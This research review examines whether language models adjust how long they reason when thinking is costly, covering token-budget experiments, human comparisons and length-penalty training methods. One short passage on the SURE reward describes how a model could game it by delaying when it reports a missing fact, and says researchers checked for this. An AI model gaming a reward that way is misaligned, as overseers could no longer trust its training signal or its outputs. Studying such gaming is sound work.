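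This is mainly a forecasting failure. If a model predicts that a problem will take 500 tokens and it actually takes 2,000, the model will plan badly however strongly it tends to save tokens.

The study lets readers compare model types, including the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5. These figures average the scores for single plans over the four benchmarks.

| Models | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
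| Qwen 2.5, instruction-tuned | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3, thinking on | 0.05 | −0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5, thinking off | −0.13 | −0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5, thinking on | −0.10 | −0.81 |
| Ten models tested both ways, thinking off | 0.17 | −0.41 |
| Ten models tested both ways, thinking on | 0.16 | −0.81 |

Thinking made almost no difference to which problems the ten models chose or how they ordered them. It made their token allowances much worse, probably because a long chain of thought is harder to predict than a short answer. Thinking did help them leave out unanswerable questions that the researchers had mixed in. The models left out 47% of these with thinking on and 26% with it off.

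Al Nazi and Roy Dipta didn't count the tokens used for planning against the budget. In a small follow-up, three models could revise their plans after each problem. Replanning used about three times as many tokens as solving, counting the text the models had to reread. If those tokens came out of the same budget, solving the problems in the order listed might be a better policy than it looks.

### Whether newer models ration better

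There is little sign of it so far. In the table above, Qwen 3.5 planned no better than Qwen 2.5 under advisory scoring. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between spending and points averaged −0.01 for the two DeepSeek-V4 models and 0.16 for the older open-weight models. The DeepSeek-V4 models also attempted a smaller share of the questions, though this may be because they write more per question and all the models had the same budget.

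Wang and colleagues found no significant link between models' general capability and how far they fell short of their best allocations. The more capable models did slightly better on average, but the study had capability scores for only five models, so even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. The GPT and Claude models in that study also ran without thinking, so their results don't show whether the leading reasoning models have improved.

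### From poor rationing to a stated price

A model that rations badly might still respond to a stated price. With a price in the prompt, it wouldn't have to look ahead to other problems, track the remaining budget or estimate what a token was worth elsewhere. It would still have to estimate whether more thinking would help on the current problem, which is a much smaller task.

The weak response to points is more worrying. In the theory section's example, tripling the reward has the same effect on the best length as cutting the price to a third. The exam prompt stated the points plainly, but they barely affected how long the models thought about each problem. If the reward has little effect on how long a model thinks, the price might well have little effect too.

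The exam prompt gives some reason for doubt, though. It ended by telling the models to "Think through each question carefully to maximize your total score." A model could take that as an instruction to work through every question in turn, whatever each was worth. Following the instruction may have hidden a response to the questions' value, just as following an instruction can look like a response to price in other experiments.

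An experimenter could test this by giving models each exam question alone, without the final instruction, and stating its points and a price per token close to the one implied by the exam's budget. If models then thought longer about questions worth more points and thought less when the price rose, their trouble in the exams would lie in working out the price. If their thinking still didn't change, poor planning could not be the explanation.

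## Comparisons across difficulty, model type and people

Most research on how long models think varies the problem but not the cost of thinking. Models usually write more about harder problems. Although some researchers see this as a sign that models weigh the cost of thinking, a model that ignores cost could do the same. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes more steps than adding two two-digit numbers, so a model that writes out every step will write more for the longer sum, whatever tokens cost.

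### What difficulty alone would do

Suppose one model ignores price and thinks until it reaches 95% of the highest accuracy possible on each problem, while another weighs cost perfectly. The table shows how many tokens each would use on five problems. Accuracy follows the same kind of curve as in the theory section's worked example, but rises at different speeds across the problems.

| Speed at which accuracy builds up | Model that ignores price | Cost-sensitive model, price 0.0001 | Cost-sensitive model, price 0.0003 |
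|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the worked example | 599 | 761 | 542 |
| Same as the worked example | 2,996 | 2,197 | 1,099 |
| Half | 5,991 | 3,008 | 811 |
| One-fifth | 14,979 | 2,939 | 0 |
| One-tenth | 29,957 | 0 | 0 |

At the lower price, both models think longer as difficulty rises across the three easiest problems, so researchers who tested only those problems could not tell from this pattern which model takes cost into account. The models differ most on the hardest problem, where the cost-sensitive one gives up at once and the other writes 30,000 tokens.

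A model's behavior on problems it has almost no chance of solving is therefore more informative than how much it writes on moderately hard ones. But a model that gives up early might only be following a habit.

### Both types of model write more about harder problems

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared three reasoning-trained models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) with three instruction-tuned ones (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models). They used 500 questions from each of levels 1, 3 and 5 of MATH, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty labels from 1 to 5, and asked every model to reason step by step.

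Output grew with difficulty by similar proportions in both types of model, but the reasoning-trained models wrote more at every level. In an invented example, a standard model might go from 200 tokens to 600 and a reasoning-trained one from 2,000 to 6,000. Both triple their output, but the second adds ten times as many tokens. Comparing only the added tokens would make it seem that reasoning training had made the model more responsive to difficulty. Zellinger and Thomson show this result in a chart without giving figures, so the proportions can only be described as roughly similar.

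The same paper puts dollar prices on mistakes and delays to help users choose between models, but the models never received these prices.

Reasoning models don't always think longer on harder problems. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more thinking tokens to square a number than to do a task that required both adding and squaring. Its accuracy was 12.5% lower on the combined task, so the shorter chain of thought doesn't mean the model found that task easier.

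### Choosing a strategy

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) conclude in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that language models become resource-rational, meaning they make good use of limited computation, even when training doesn't reward them for saving it. This is a stronger claim than that length increases with difficulty.

The task is like a puzzle about a lamp and up to 16 switches, two of which control the lamp. The model is given the rule that connects those two switches to the lamp, and a record of trials showing which switches were on and whether the lamp lit. From these, it has to work out which two switches control the lamp. Under the AND rule, the lamp lights when both are on. Under XOR, it lights when exactly one is on, and under XNOR, when both are on or both are off.

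One way to solve the puzzle is to check each pair of switches against the record, which Hu and colleagues call permutation. Another, which they call elimination, is to go through the record trial by trial and rule out pairs that don't fit. In the worst case the two strategies take a similar number of steps, but elimination requires the solver to keep track of every pair that is still possible.

The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles covering ten rules and gave them to two reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3, and to their instruction-tuned counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. Another language model labelled the strategy in each solution. Its labels matched human ones in 86% of the 100 examples checked.

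With three switches, the models mostly tested one pair at a time. As the number of switches grew, both the reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models used elimination more. On XOR and XNOR puzzles, this shift was weaker for the DeepSeek models and almost absent for the Qwen models.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed close to perfect on every rule. DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the number of switches grew, and when it had to answer without any working, its accuracy collapsed almost immediately. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more when there were more switches or trials, and more for XOR and XNOR than for the other rules.

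Hu and colleagues explain the choice of strategy by whether elimination rules out enough pairs to justify the extra bookkeeping. They argue that it does under AND, where a single trial can rule out many pairs, but not under XOR, where trials rule out pairs too slowly. But XOR trials can rule out more pairs than AND trials. Suppose eight of 16 switches are on, and all 120 possible pairs are equally likely. Under AND, 28 pairs remain if the lamp lights and 92 if it doesn't, so a trial rules out 43 pairs on average. Under XOR, 64 remain if it lights and 56 if it doesn't, so a trial rules out 60 on average.

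The bookkeeping is a better explanation. When the lamp lights under AND, the solver can cross out every switch that was off and continue with a short list. Under XOR, every switch could still be one of the two, so the solver has to keep track of pairs.

A model could sensibly choose the strategy with simpler bookkeeping without considering how much thinking each strategy takes. A model that optimized only for accuracy would also choose the strategy with fewer chances for error, and checking 120 pairs one by one offers many more chances for error than checking three. The models may also have learned from human-written solutions which method suits which puzzle.

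Hu and colleagues' results show that models adapt their method to the task, even without reasoning training, but not that resource rationality emerges by itself. The study didn't vary cost, so it can't show whether the models respond to it. To test whether they chose efficiently, researchers would need to make them use both strategies on the same puzzles and compare accuracy and tokens.

Hu and colleagues also suggest that the models may produce longer chains of thought because they can't keep track of many intermediate results without writing them down. The extra length would then reflect a limitation rather than a decision about resources.

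### Questions with no answer

Once a model has established that a question can't be answered because a necessary fact is missing, further thinking is wasted. A cost-sensitive model should therefore stop early, as it does on the hardest problem in the table.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning-trained models from six families alongside instruction-tuned versions. Some questions were school mathematics problems with one piece of information removed, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. The right response was to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for the missing information.

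All the reasoning-trained versions did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned versions as a group did better on the unanswerable ones. The difference between the two types came from four of the six pairs.

The reasoning-trained models also tended to write longer chains of thought when there was no answer, though the evidence is modest, with an estimated 85% probability that the true average was higher. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was, so by writing long chains of thought the models also failed to follow an instruction.

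The models needed at most about a quarter of the chain of thought to identify what was missing. The remaining reasoning may have been redundant, though some of it could have been a reasonable attempt to infer the missing fact from the rest of the question.

Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute both the poor abstention and the long chains of thought to reasoning training. Their evidence is stronger for abstention. The instruction-tuned models showed no clear difference in length between answerable and unanswerable questions, but the margin of error was more than 700 tokens in either direction, so they too may have written hundreds of tokens more on the unanswerable ones.

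The researchers also stopped every response at 10,000 tokens. A model that was still reasoning at that point would have produced a long response and probably not abstained, so this limit could explain part of both results.

Tokens had no price in this experiment, so even pure waste would not show how the models respond to one. (Tsvilodub and colleagues went on to train some of them to stop sooner.)

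### People offered a bonus

The same study also tested people, who had to say whether each question was answerable and then type either an answer or an explanation of what was missing. Of 126 participants, 83 passed the attention check. They took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. These times include typing, so they are only a rough measure of thought.

Some questions were worth many points and others few, and points counted towards a bonus of up to £0.20 on top of participants' £1.20 fee. For the remaining questions, the instructions didn't mention points. People took about 13% longer on high-value questions than on those that didn't mention points (plausible range 1% to 26%), and most of this increase came from common-sense questions. Their typed answers were also probably more accurate on high-value questions than on low-value ones.

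The theory predicts this for someone whose time is valuable. The participants could have spent any extra minutes on something else, so thinking longer already meant giving something up, and a larger reward made more thinking worthwhile.

But the evidence that people responded to the size of the bonus is weak. The 13% figure compares instructions that mention points with instructions that don't, so merely mentioning points may have made people more careful. A difference in the time people spent on high-value and low-value questions would be more convincing. Tsvilodub and colleagues also didn't offer the models points, so the experiment can't show whether people respond more to rewards than models do.

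### Thinking tokens and human response times

In November 2025, de Varda and colleagues published a larger comparison with people in the journal PNAS, titled *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They used "cost" to mean how much thinking a problem takes, measured in seconds for people and tokens for models. They did not study what happens when each second or token becomes more expensive.

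MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study that gave people and reasoning-trained models the same problems, of seven types. The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic needed the least thought from both, and the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, needed the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and reached 0.97 across types. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven averages, one for each type. The 0.57 is based on many more problems, and means that human response times account for about a third of the variation in the model's token counts within a type.

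PNAS then published three critical letters. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, whose lead author, Yueqing Hu, wrote one of them, summarises the dispute.

- Vankov and colleagues argued that models may have learned to be wordy instead of allocating effort to each problem. They noted that gpt-oss-120b wrote at length even about 2 + 2.
- Yueqing Hu argued that the chain of thought may help a model to produce its next words without faithfully recording the computation behind them.
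- Dujmović compared birds with cars to argue that two systems can behave similarly without working in the same way.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is real and needs an explanation, but that it does not show that people and models think by the same mechanism.

Both gpt-oss models almost always wrote more for harder sums, such as those with more numbers to add, so a fixed habit of wordiness can't fully explain how much they write. But it is disputed whether token counts measure mental effort. Even if they do, writing more for harder problems would not show that models respond to the cost of thinking. People and models could both need more steps for harder problems, while only people hurried when thinking cost more.

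Instruction-tuned models may show a similar correlation with human response times. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and eight models to choose the better of two explanations for events in a short story. After adjusting for question length, he found a correlation of 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which he prompted to think step by step. The difference could be due to chance. All seven reasoning-trained models had higher correlations than DeepSeek-V3, but one was only 0.23.

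Arthur prompted the models to answer as quickly as possible while prioritizing accuracy. He used the same wording throughout, so we can't tell from the study whether the request shortened their thinking.

The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought may track human difficulty less closely if the model was trained on another model's output. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites earlier work by Yueqing Hu and colleagues in which the average correlation between length and human response times was 0.64 in the original models and 0.34 in models trained to imitate them, though the imitating models still wrote long chains of thought.

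### Failed attempts

Average lengths can hide differences in when people and models stop trying. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, June 2026) reanalysed three of the tasks from the PNAS study and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

| Task | People | Reasoning-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured-grid puzzles | Failed attempts shorter | Failed attempts longer |
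| Intuitive judgements | Failed attempts perhaps shorter | Failed attempts longer |
| Relational reasoning | Failed attempts shorter | Failed attempts shorter |

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The relational reasoning result for models is unreliable because each model made only five to eight mistakes. When Wang analysed people and models together on that task, the models' failed attempts came out longer instead.

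Apparently, some people failed quickly because they gave up, while others worked hard and still got the answer wrong. Among failed attempts at the grid puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79.

Each model attempted each problem only once, so the results for models compare different models on the same problem and don't show that a particular model writes more when it fails. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong on the relational reasoning task, so longer failures may not be specific to reasoning-trained models.

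Wang suggests that people may stop when further work seems unlikely to help, while models continue to treat it as promising. This would fit the idea that thinking is costly for people but not for models. But even a perfectly cost-sensitive reasoner could spend longer on failed attempts than on successful ones.

Suppose two-thirds of a set of problems are solvable, and on those problems each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the solution. The reasoner can't tell in advance which problems are solvable, but it recognises a solution when it finds one. The longer it works without success, the more likely it is that the problem has no solution. If a right answer earns 1 point and each token costs $c$, the best time to give up is after

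$$t = 1000 \ln\left(2\left(\frac{0.001}{c} - 1\right)\right)$$

tokens. At a price of 0.0001, that is 2,890 tokens, while successful attempts average 830. If the price triples, the reasoner gives up after 1,540 tokens, and successful attempts average 580. Failed attempts are longer than successful ones at both prices, although the reasoner has responded strongly to the change.

When a model thinks for a long time and still fails, that is therefore not evidence that it ignores the price. A more useful test would measure how long a model works on an unsolvable problem before giving up, and whether that time changes with the price.

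Wang proposes giving the same model different token budgets on the same problem to measure how much accuracy improves with extra thinking. The results would show whether thinking at length is worthwhile overall, even though some long attempts end in wrong answers.

### Whether models are known to be cost-insensitive

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, the planning study discussed earlier, says that language models are insensitive to cost and poor at using the right amount of computation for a task. It supports these two claims by citing the work by De Sabbata and colleagues and three other papers. Those three are about overthinking simple sums such as 2 + 3, underthinking, and finding the best amount of thinking. Their subjects fit the claim about the amount of computation better than the claim about cost.

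One might expect a model to overthink if it faces no penalty for using tokens. Underthinking is harder to explain this way, because such a model has no reason to save tokens when using more would help. Together, the two problems suggest that models misjudge how much thought a task needs, but they could still think less when thinking costs more.

The planning study also has its own evidence that models write text they don't need. Its researchers had models play four-in-a-row, a board game similar to noughts and crosses. They then deleted parts of the finished chains of thought from three models and asked for a new move. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the move on 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences cut the figure to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the analysis of later moves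 reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

The models apparently didn't need most of their analysis of later moves once they had written the rest. But they may have used that analysis while writing the rest. If a model looked several moves ahead and then wrote "this move is safe", the restored paragraphs could contain that conclusion without the analysis that led to it.

At high effort, gpt-oss-120b considered more moves and won more often than at medium effort. Models that searched more also tended to win more.

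The study is reasonable evidence that models write some unnecessary text when there is no penalty for length, but not that they would keep writing it if every token lowered their score.

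## What training with a cost changes

During training, developers can lower a model's score for every token it generates. Several groups have done this, and their models think less as a result. Whether such a model also adjusts when the penalty changes depends on what it could learn about the penalty during training.

### A price of zero

*e1* expresses the value of a model's answers, after paying for the thinking, as

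$$J = \mathbb{E}[R - \lambda T],$$

where $R$ is the reward for a right answer, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. Rewarding only right answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. At that price, 10,000 extra tokens are worth writing if they raise the chance of a right answer by one in a million. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example from a model that generates queries. Training on quality alone raised the quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%, and the median chain of thought grew from 52 tokens to 62.

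A length penalty makes $\lambda$ positive. The table shows four invented attempts at one question, first without a penalty and then with a penalty of 0.0001 per token. The relative score compares each attempt with its group, as in DeepSeek's method.

| Attempt | Reward, accuracy only | Relative score | Reward with penalty | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.07 |
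| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1 | +0.58 | 0.7 | +0.53 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −1.73 | −0.1 | −1.60 |

Training reinforces all three right answers equally when there is no penalty. With the penalty, training reinforces the shortest answer twice as much as the second shortest and does not reinforce the longest.

That recipe divides by the group's standard deviation, so when all the attempts at a question are right, a tiny length penalty pushes the model towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one. Suppose the attempts are 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 tokens long. Accuracy alone gives each a relative score of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. With the penalty, the scores run from +1.34 for the shortest attempt to −1.34 for the longest. A penalty one hundredth the size would give the same scores, because the division cancels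 out the difference. This may help explain the e1 experiment described earlier, in which a very small penalty shortened the model's answers but the number of points in the prompt made no difference.

When every attempt at a problem is wrong, a length penalty that ignores quality still scores the shortest attempt highest, so training reinforces the quickest failure. RecGPT-Mobile-V2 reports a roughly similar collapse under such a penalty. At first the penalty seemed to work, with quality at 72.8% and a median chain of thought of 6 tokens. As training continued, the share of responses with any chain of thought fell from 72% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below where it had started.

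### A fixed cost teaches a shorter habit

When the penalty is fixed and never appears in the prompt, the model can't learn to associate any words with a higher or lower price. It learns how much to write at the training price. It may still learn to write more on hard problems than on easy ones, but this training doesn't teach it to write less when a user states a price three times as high.

In 2024, De Sabbata and colleagues developed an early method for training models to reason with fewer tokens. Its reward, based on the value of computation, was the amount by which a chain of thought raised the log-probability of the right answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. The model wrote four chains for each question, and the researchers retrained it on those that scored above average. Two Llama models trained this way wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens than with a similar method that ignored length,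 and were slightly more accurate. They also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones. These were small base models whose chains averaged about 200 tokens, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the reward for a right answer by a number slightly below 1 for every thinking token. With a discount factor of 0.9999, right answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens get rewards of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.61, close to those in the table above. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly.

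They also proved that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximizes accuracy and only then minimizes length. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time with 2,000 tokens, and another is right 79% of the time with 500. At a factor of 0.9999, the second policy has the higher expected reward, 0.75 against 0.65. At 0.999999, the first does, 0.798 against 0.790. A very mild discount therefore removes only tokens that add nothing to accuracy.

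The researchers aimed for this mild range by trying several factors and keeping the one that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. On GSM8K, answers became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5-7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, and on the MATH problems they became about 22% shorter for both. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in each case. The researchers also trained two larger models on one collection of maths problems and tested them on four others. Answers became 33% to 43% shorter for Phi-4 and 14% to 21.5% shorter for Qwen2.5-14B. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 1.2-point drop to a 10-point gain, but the biggest gains were on a contest with few problems, where chance can strongly affect the score.

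The shorter reasoning carried over to new maths problems. But each discount factor produced a separate model, and none of them could detect from a prompt that tokens had become more expensive. All four main models were instruction-tuned, so developers can train a model to reason briefly without first training it to reason at length.

A penalty can also make a reasoning-trained model's responses much shorter. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over six maths, science and programming benchmarks, an ordinary penalty on the whole response cut its length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 and left accuracy at about 42%. A more complex version, which rewarded individual steps and adapted the penalty to them, reached 46.5% accuracy with 4,367 tokens. But on MATH-500,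 the easiest of the maths sets, the ordinary penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 points while cutting length by two-thirds.

### Penalising only the useless part

Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized redundant text instead of every token. Their reward, SURE, was for questions that might be missing information. Another language model found the first sentence in each chain of thought that identified a gap, and the sentences after it counted as waste. If that sentence was the tenth of 40, 75% of the chain was waste. A right response scored 1 point with no waste and 0.625 with 75% waste.

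A model could game this reward by waiting longer to say that it has noticed the gap. The researchers checked for this and found that the reasoning chains became shorter, while the model mentioned the gap at about the same point or earlier.

They compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that also subtracted 0.0001 per token above a minimum length. They then gave the models a different prompt that said the task was very important and asked for detailed reasoning. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens under the usual prompt and the increase under the new one.

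| Reward in training | Unanswerable | Answerable | Extra on unanswerable | Extra on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | 1,055 | +293 | +160 |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | +341 | +158 |
| Accuracy minus length | 243 | 275 | +103 | +91 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | +354 | +134 |

SURE made reasoning chains 44% shorter on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 percentage points. The ordinary length penalty shortened them much more and lowered that accuracy by 9 points. All three rewards made the models better at recognising unanswerable questions.

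Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the ordinary penalty made thinking less flexible, because models trained with it added the fewest tokens under the new prompt. Relative to their usual length, though, these models added more than the original models, roughly 42% against 23% on unanswerable questions and 33% against 15% on answerable ones. These figures are rough because the usual lengths come from four models and the extra tokens from only the smaller ones. The penalty seems to have shortened the models' usual thinking without removing their ability to think longer. Since the new prompt asked for detail, the extra tokens show that the models could follow a request, but not that they weighed the importance of the task against the cost of thinking.

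### Showing the model a changing budget

A model can learn to respond to cost only if, during training, the cost varies, the prompt shows it, and the best length of reasoning changes with it. An experiment by Marjanović and colleagues illustrates why the last condition matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt stated a token budget, and they tried two ways of rewarding the model for keeping to it.

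One version of the length reward gave a bonus for any response shorter than the budget. The model learned to write very short responses whatever the budget was. A 20-token response gets the same bonus under a budget of 300 tokens as under one of 3,000, so the model could earn it without adjusting to the budget. The other version gave the bonus only for responses close to the budget in length, within 600 tokens at first and within 100 by the end of training. That model adjusted its length, and its accuracy rose when the prompt asked for more thinking. In one example it checked whether it was still within 300 tokens. But it remained less accurate than a model trained without any length reward.

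Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning-trained model and about 40,000 maths problems. Each prompt ended with a request to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random from between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens written. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3 of a point. If the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens on 17 × 24, a model that stops with the right answer at token 60 loses 0.58. This reward teaches a model to fill its budget, which is nearly the opposite of economising.

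A second version treated the token target as a maximum. A correct answer that used the maximum earned a reward of 0.5, and each token saved added 0.0003, up to a total of 1. This is closer to penalizing each token used, and the model often matched or beat the exact version with up to half the tokens.

On maths, the exact version's average length was within about 3% of the target, though overshoots and undershoots partly cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error, where they don't cancel, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. The exact version scored about 1 percentage point below the same model trained without length targets, and the maximum version matched that model. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20 to 25 points higher than a model whose thinking the software cut short, so they had learned to reason briefly instead of just stopping early.

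The model also responded to length targets on subjects outside its training, but less precisely. Its average length was off by 21% on science and law-school admission questions and by 41% on general-knowledge questions. Aggarwal and Welleck tested only targets within the trained range, worded as they were in training, so their results don't show how the model would respond to a budget of 10,000 tokens or to a price.

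*e1* varies a percentage instead of a number of tokens, with prompts that ask for between 20% and 100% effort. It argues that no fixed penalty per token suits every question. A penalty large enough to matter on an easy question makes a hard one not worth attempting, and one small enough to allow the attempt hardly affects the easy question. In training, a right answer earns the reward only if it is short enough compared with the model's other right answers to the same question. If those average 2,000 tokens, the limit is 5,000 tokens at 100% effort, 2,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 20%. Below 40%, the limit is lower than the model's current average, so training keeps pushing the length down as long as shorter attempts still succeed.

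On maths, models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters produced about a third as much text as before, with equal or better accuracy. Even at full effort, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. Token use and accuracy also rose with the effort percentage on science, law-school and general-knowledge questions, which were not in the training data. Compared with the original model, e1 did better on the law-school questions and worse on the other two sets, and used fewer tokens on all three.

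Early in training, e1 wrote about the same amount at every effort level, although it was already a reasoning-trained model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its sensitivity to effort level therefore came from further training with a varied target, not from its earlier reasoning training.

A percentage, like an effort setting, isn't a price. The developers suggest that a user with a price in mind could convert it into a percentage. The user would then be doing work that a cost-sensitive model would do itself.

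### A controller outside the model

Ni and colleagues left the reasoning model unchanged and applied the cost of thinking to the separate controller described earlier. The controller's network predicts whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer would be right, whether stopping at any later point would give a right answer, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A simple rule then combines these predictions into a decision to stop or continue.

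The researchers tested five penalties, from 0.000002 to 0.00005 of a point per token, or 0.02 to 0.5 of a point per 10,000 tokens. To adapt to a new penalty, they refitted the rule or moved its threshold. The version they examined most closely has only six adjustable numbers. At low penalties, it relied mainly on how much the model had already written and rarely stopped the model. At high penalties, it stopped the model wherever finishing seemed unlikely to improve the current answer.

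The controller also worked on tasks it had not trained on. After training only on maths, it reduced OLMo-3-7B-Think's tokens on programming problems by 30% to 44% and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In a text game about science experiments, it removed 85% of the thinking without lowering the score. In a second game, about household tasks, thinking had raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%. The controller could remove between none and 20% of that thinking before success began to fall, depending on the version, though the margins of error were wide.

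Together, the model and controller are cost-sensitive and can respond to prices the network was not trained on. The reasoning model itself never receives the price, and without the controller it would write the same chain of thought at all five prices. The controller shortens the reasoning by choosing when to cut it off.

Ni and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch on accuracy minus token cost. It learned either never to stop or always to stop. Once a network almost always makes the same choice, training rarely samples the alternative and so can't correct the behavior. Including a token cost in training therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible response to it, even in a component that only decides when to stop.

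### Whether training explains differences between generations

DeepSeek-R1's recipe, published in January 2025, had no length penalty. Several developers have since disclosed training that does include a cost.

- The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with L1's exact reward and 100 with its maximum version. The prompts stated one of five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.
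- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only as a response nears the maximum length. For right answers, the penalty is weaker on problems that the model rarely solves.
- DeepSeek-V4, also from 2026, had a separate length penalty for each effort mode. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the penalty per token in its successor falls exponentially as the effort value in the prompt rises.
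- Reflection, an American AI company, combined an effort input with a linear length penalty, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains.

These disclosures make it plausible that newer models respond to effort settings because developers trained them to. That would fit with requested budgets having almost no effect on DeepSeek-R1 while effort settings have large effects on recent agents. The disclosures don't show that newer models have become better at weighing costs in general. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI haven't published the full rewards behind their current models, so outsiders can't check this explanation for the most widely used models.

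A fixed penalty could also create a misleading difference between model generations. Suppose an older model writes 3,000 tokens at both a low and a high price, and a newer one writes 1,000 at both. Neither responds to the price, but a user might conclude that the newer model is more sensitive to it because it is cheaper to run. A user could also make the reverse mistake, because a newer model that writes more than its predecessor might still cut back more sharply when tokens become expensive.

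Training on visible effort values is more likely to have produced some real sensitivity to cost. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each effort value corresponds to a token price in the training reward, so the model has practised thinking less when a number in the prompt signals that tokens cost more. But a user who writes "each token costs 0.0003 of a point" uses different words and a different scale from those used in training. L1 and e1 kept their response when the subject changed but the wording stayed the same. My guess is that a change of wording is harder for small models than for large ones, which can work out what a stated price implies.

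The explanation would be fairly easy to test on an open-weight model. Researchers could train one copy with a fixed penalty and another with token prices and rewards that vary and are stated in the prompt, then test both with prices and wordings not used in training. If only the second copy thought less at higher prices, and it thought just as long when the price and reward both tripled, varied training would have taught it to use a price. If the second copy responded only to the wording used in its training, the effort training of recent models probably hasn't made them sensitive to cost in general.
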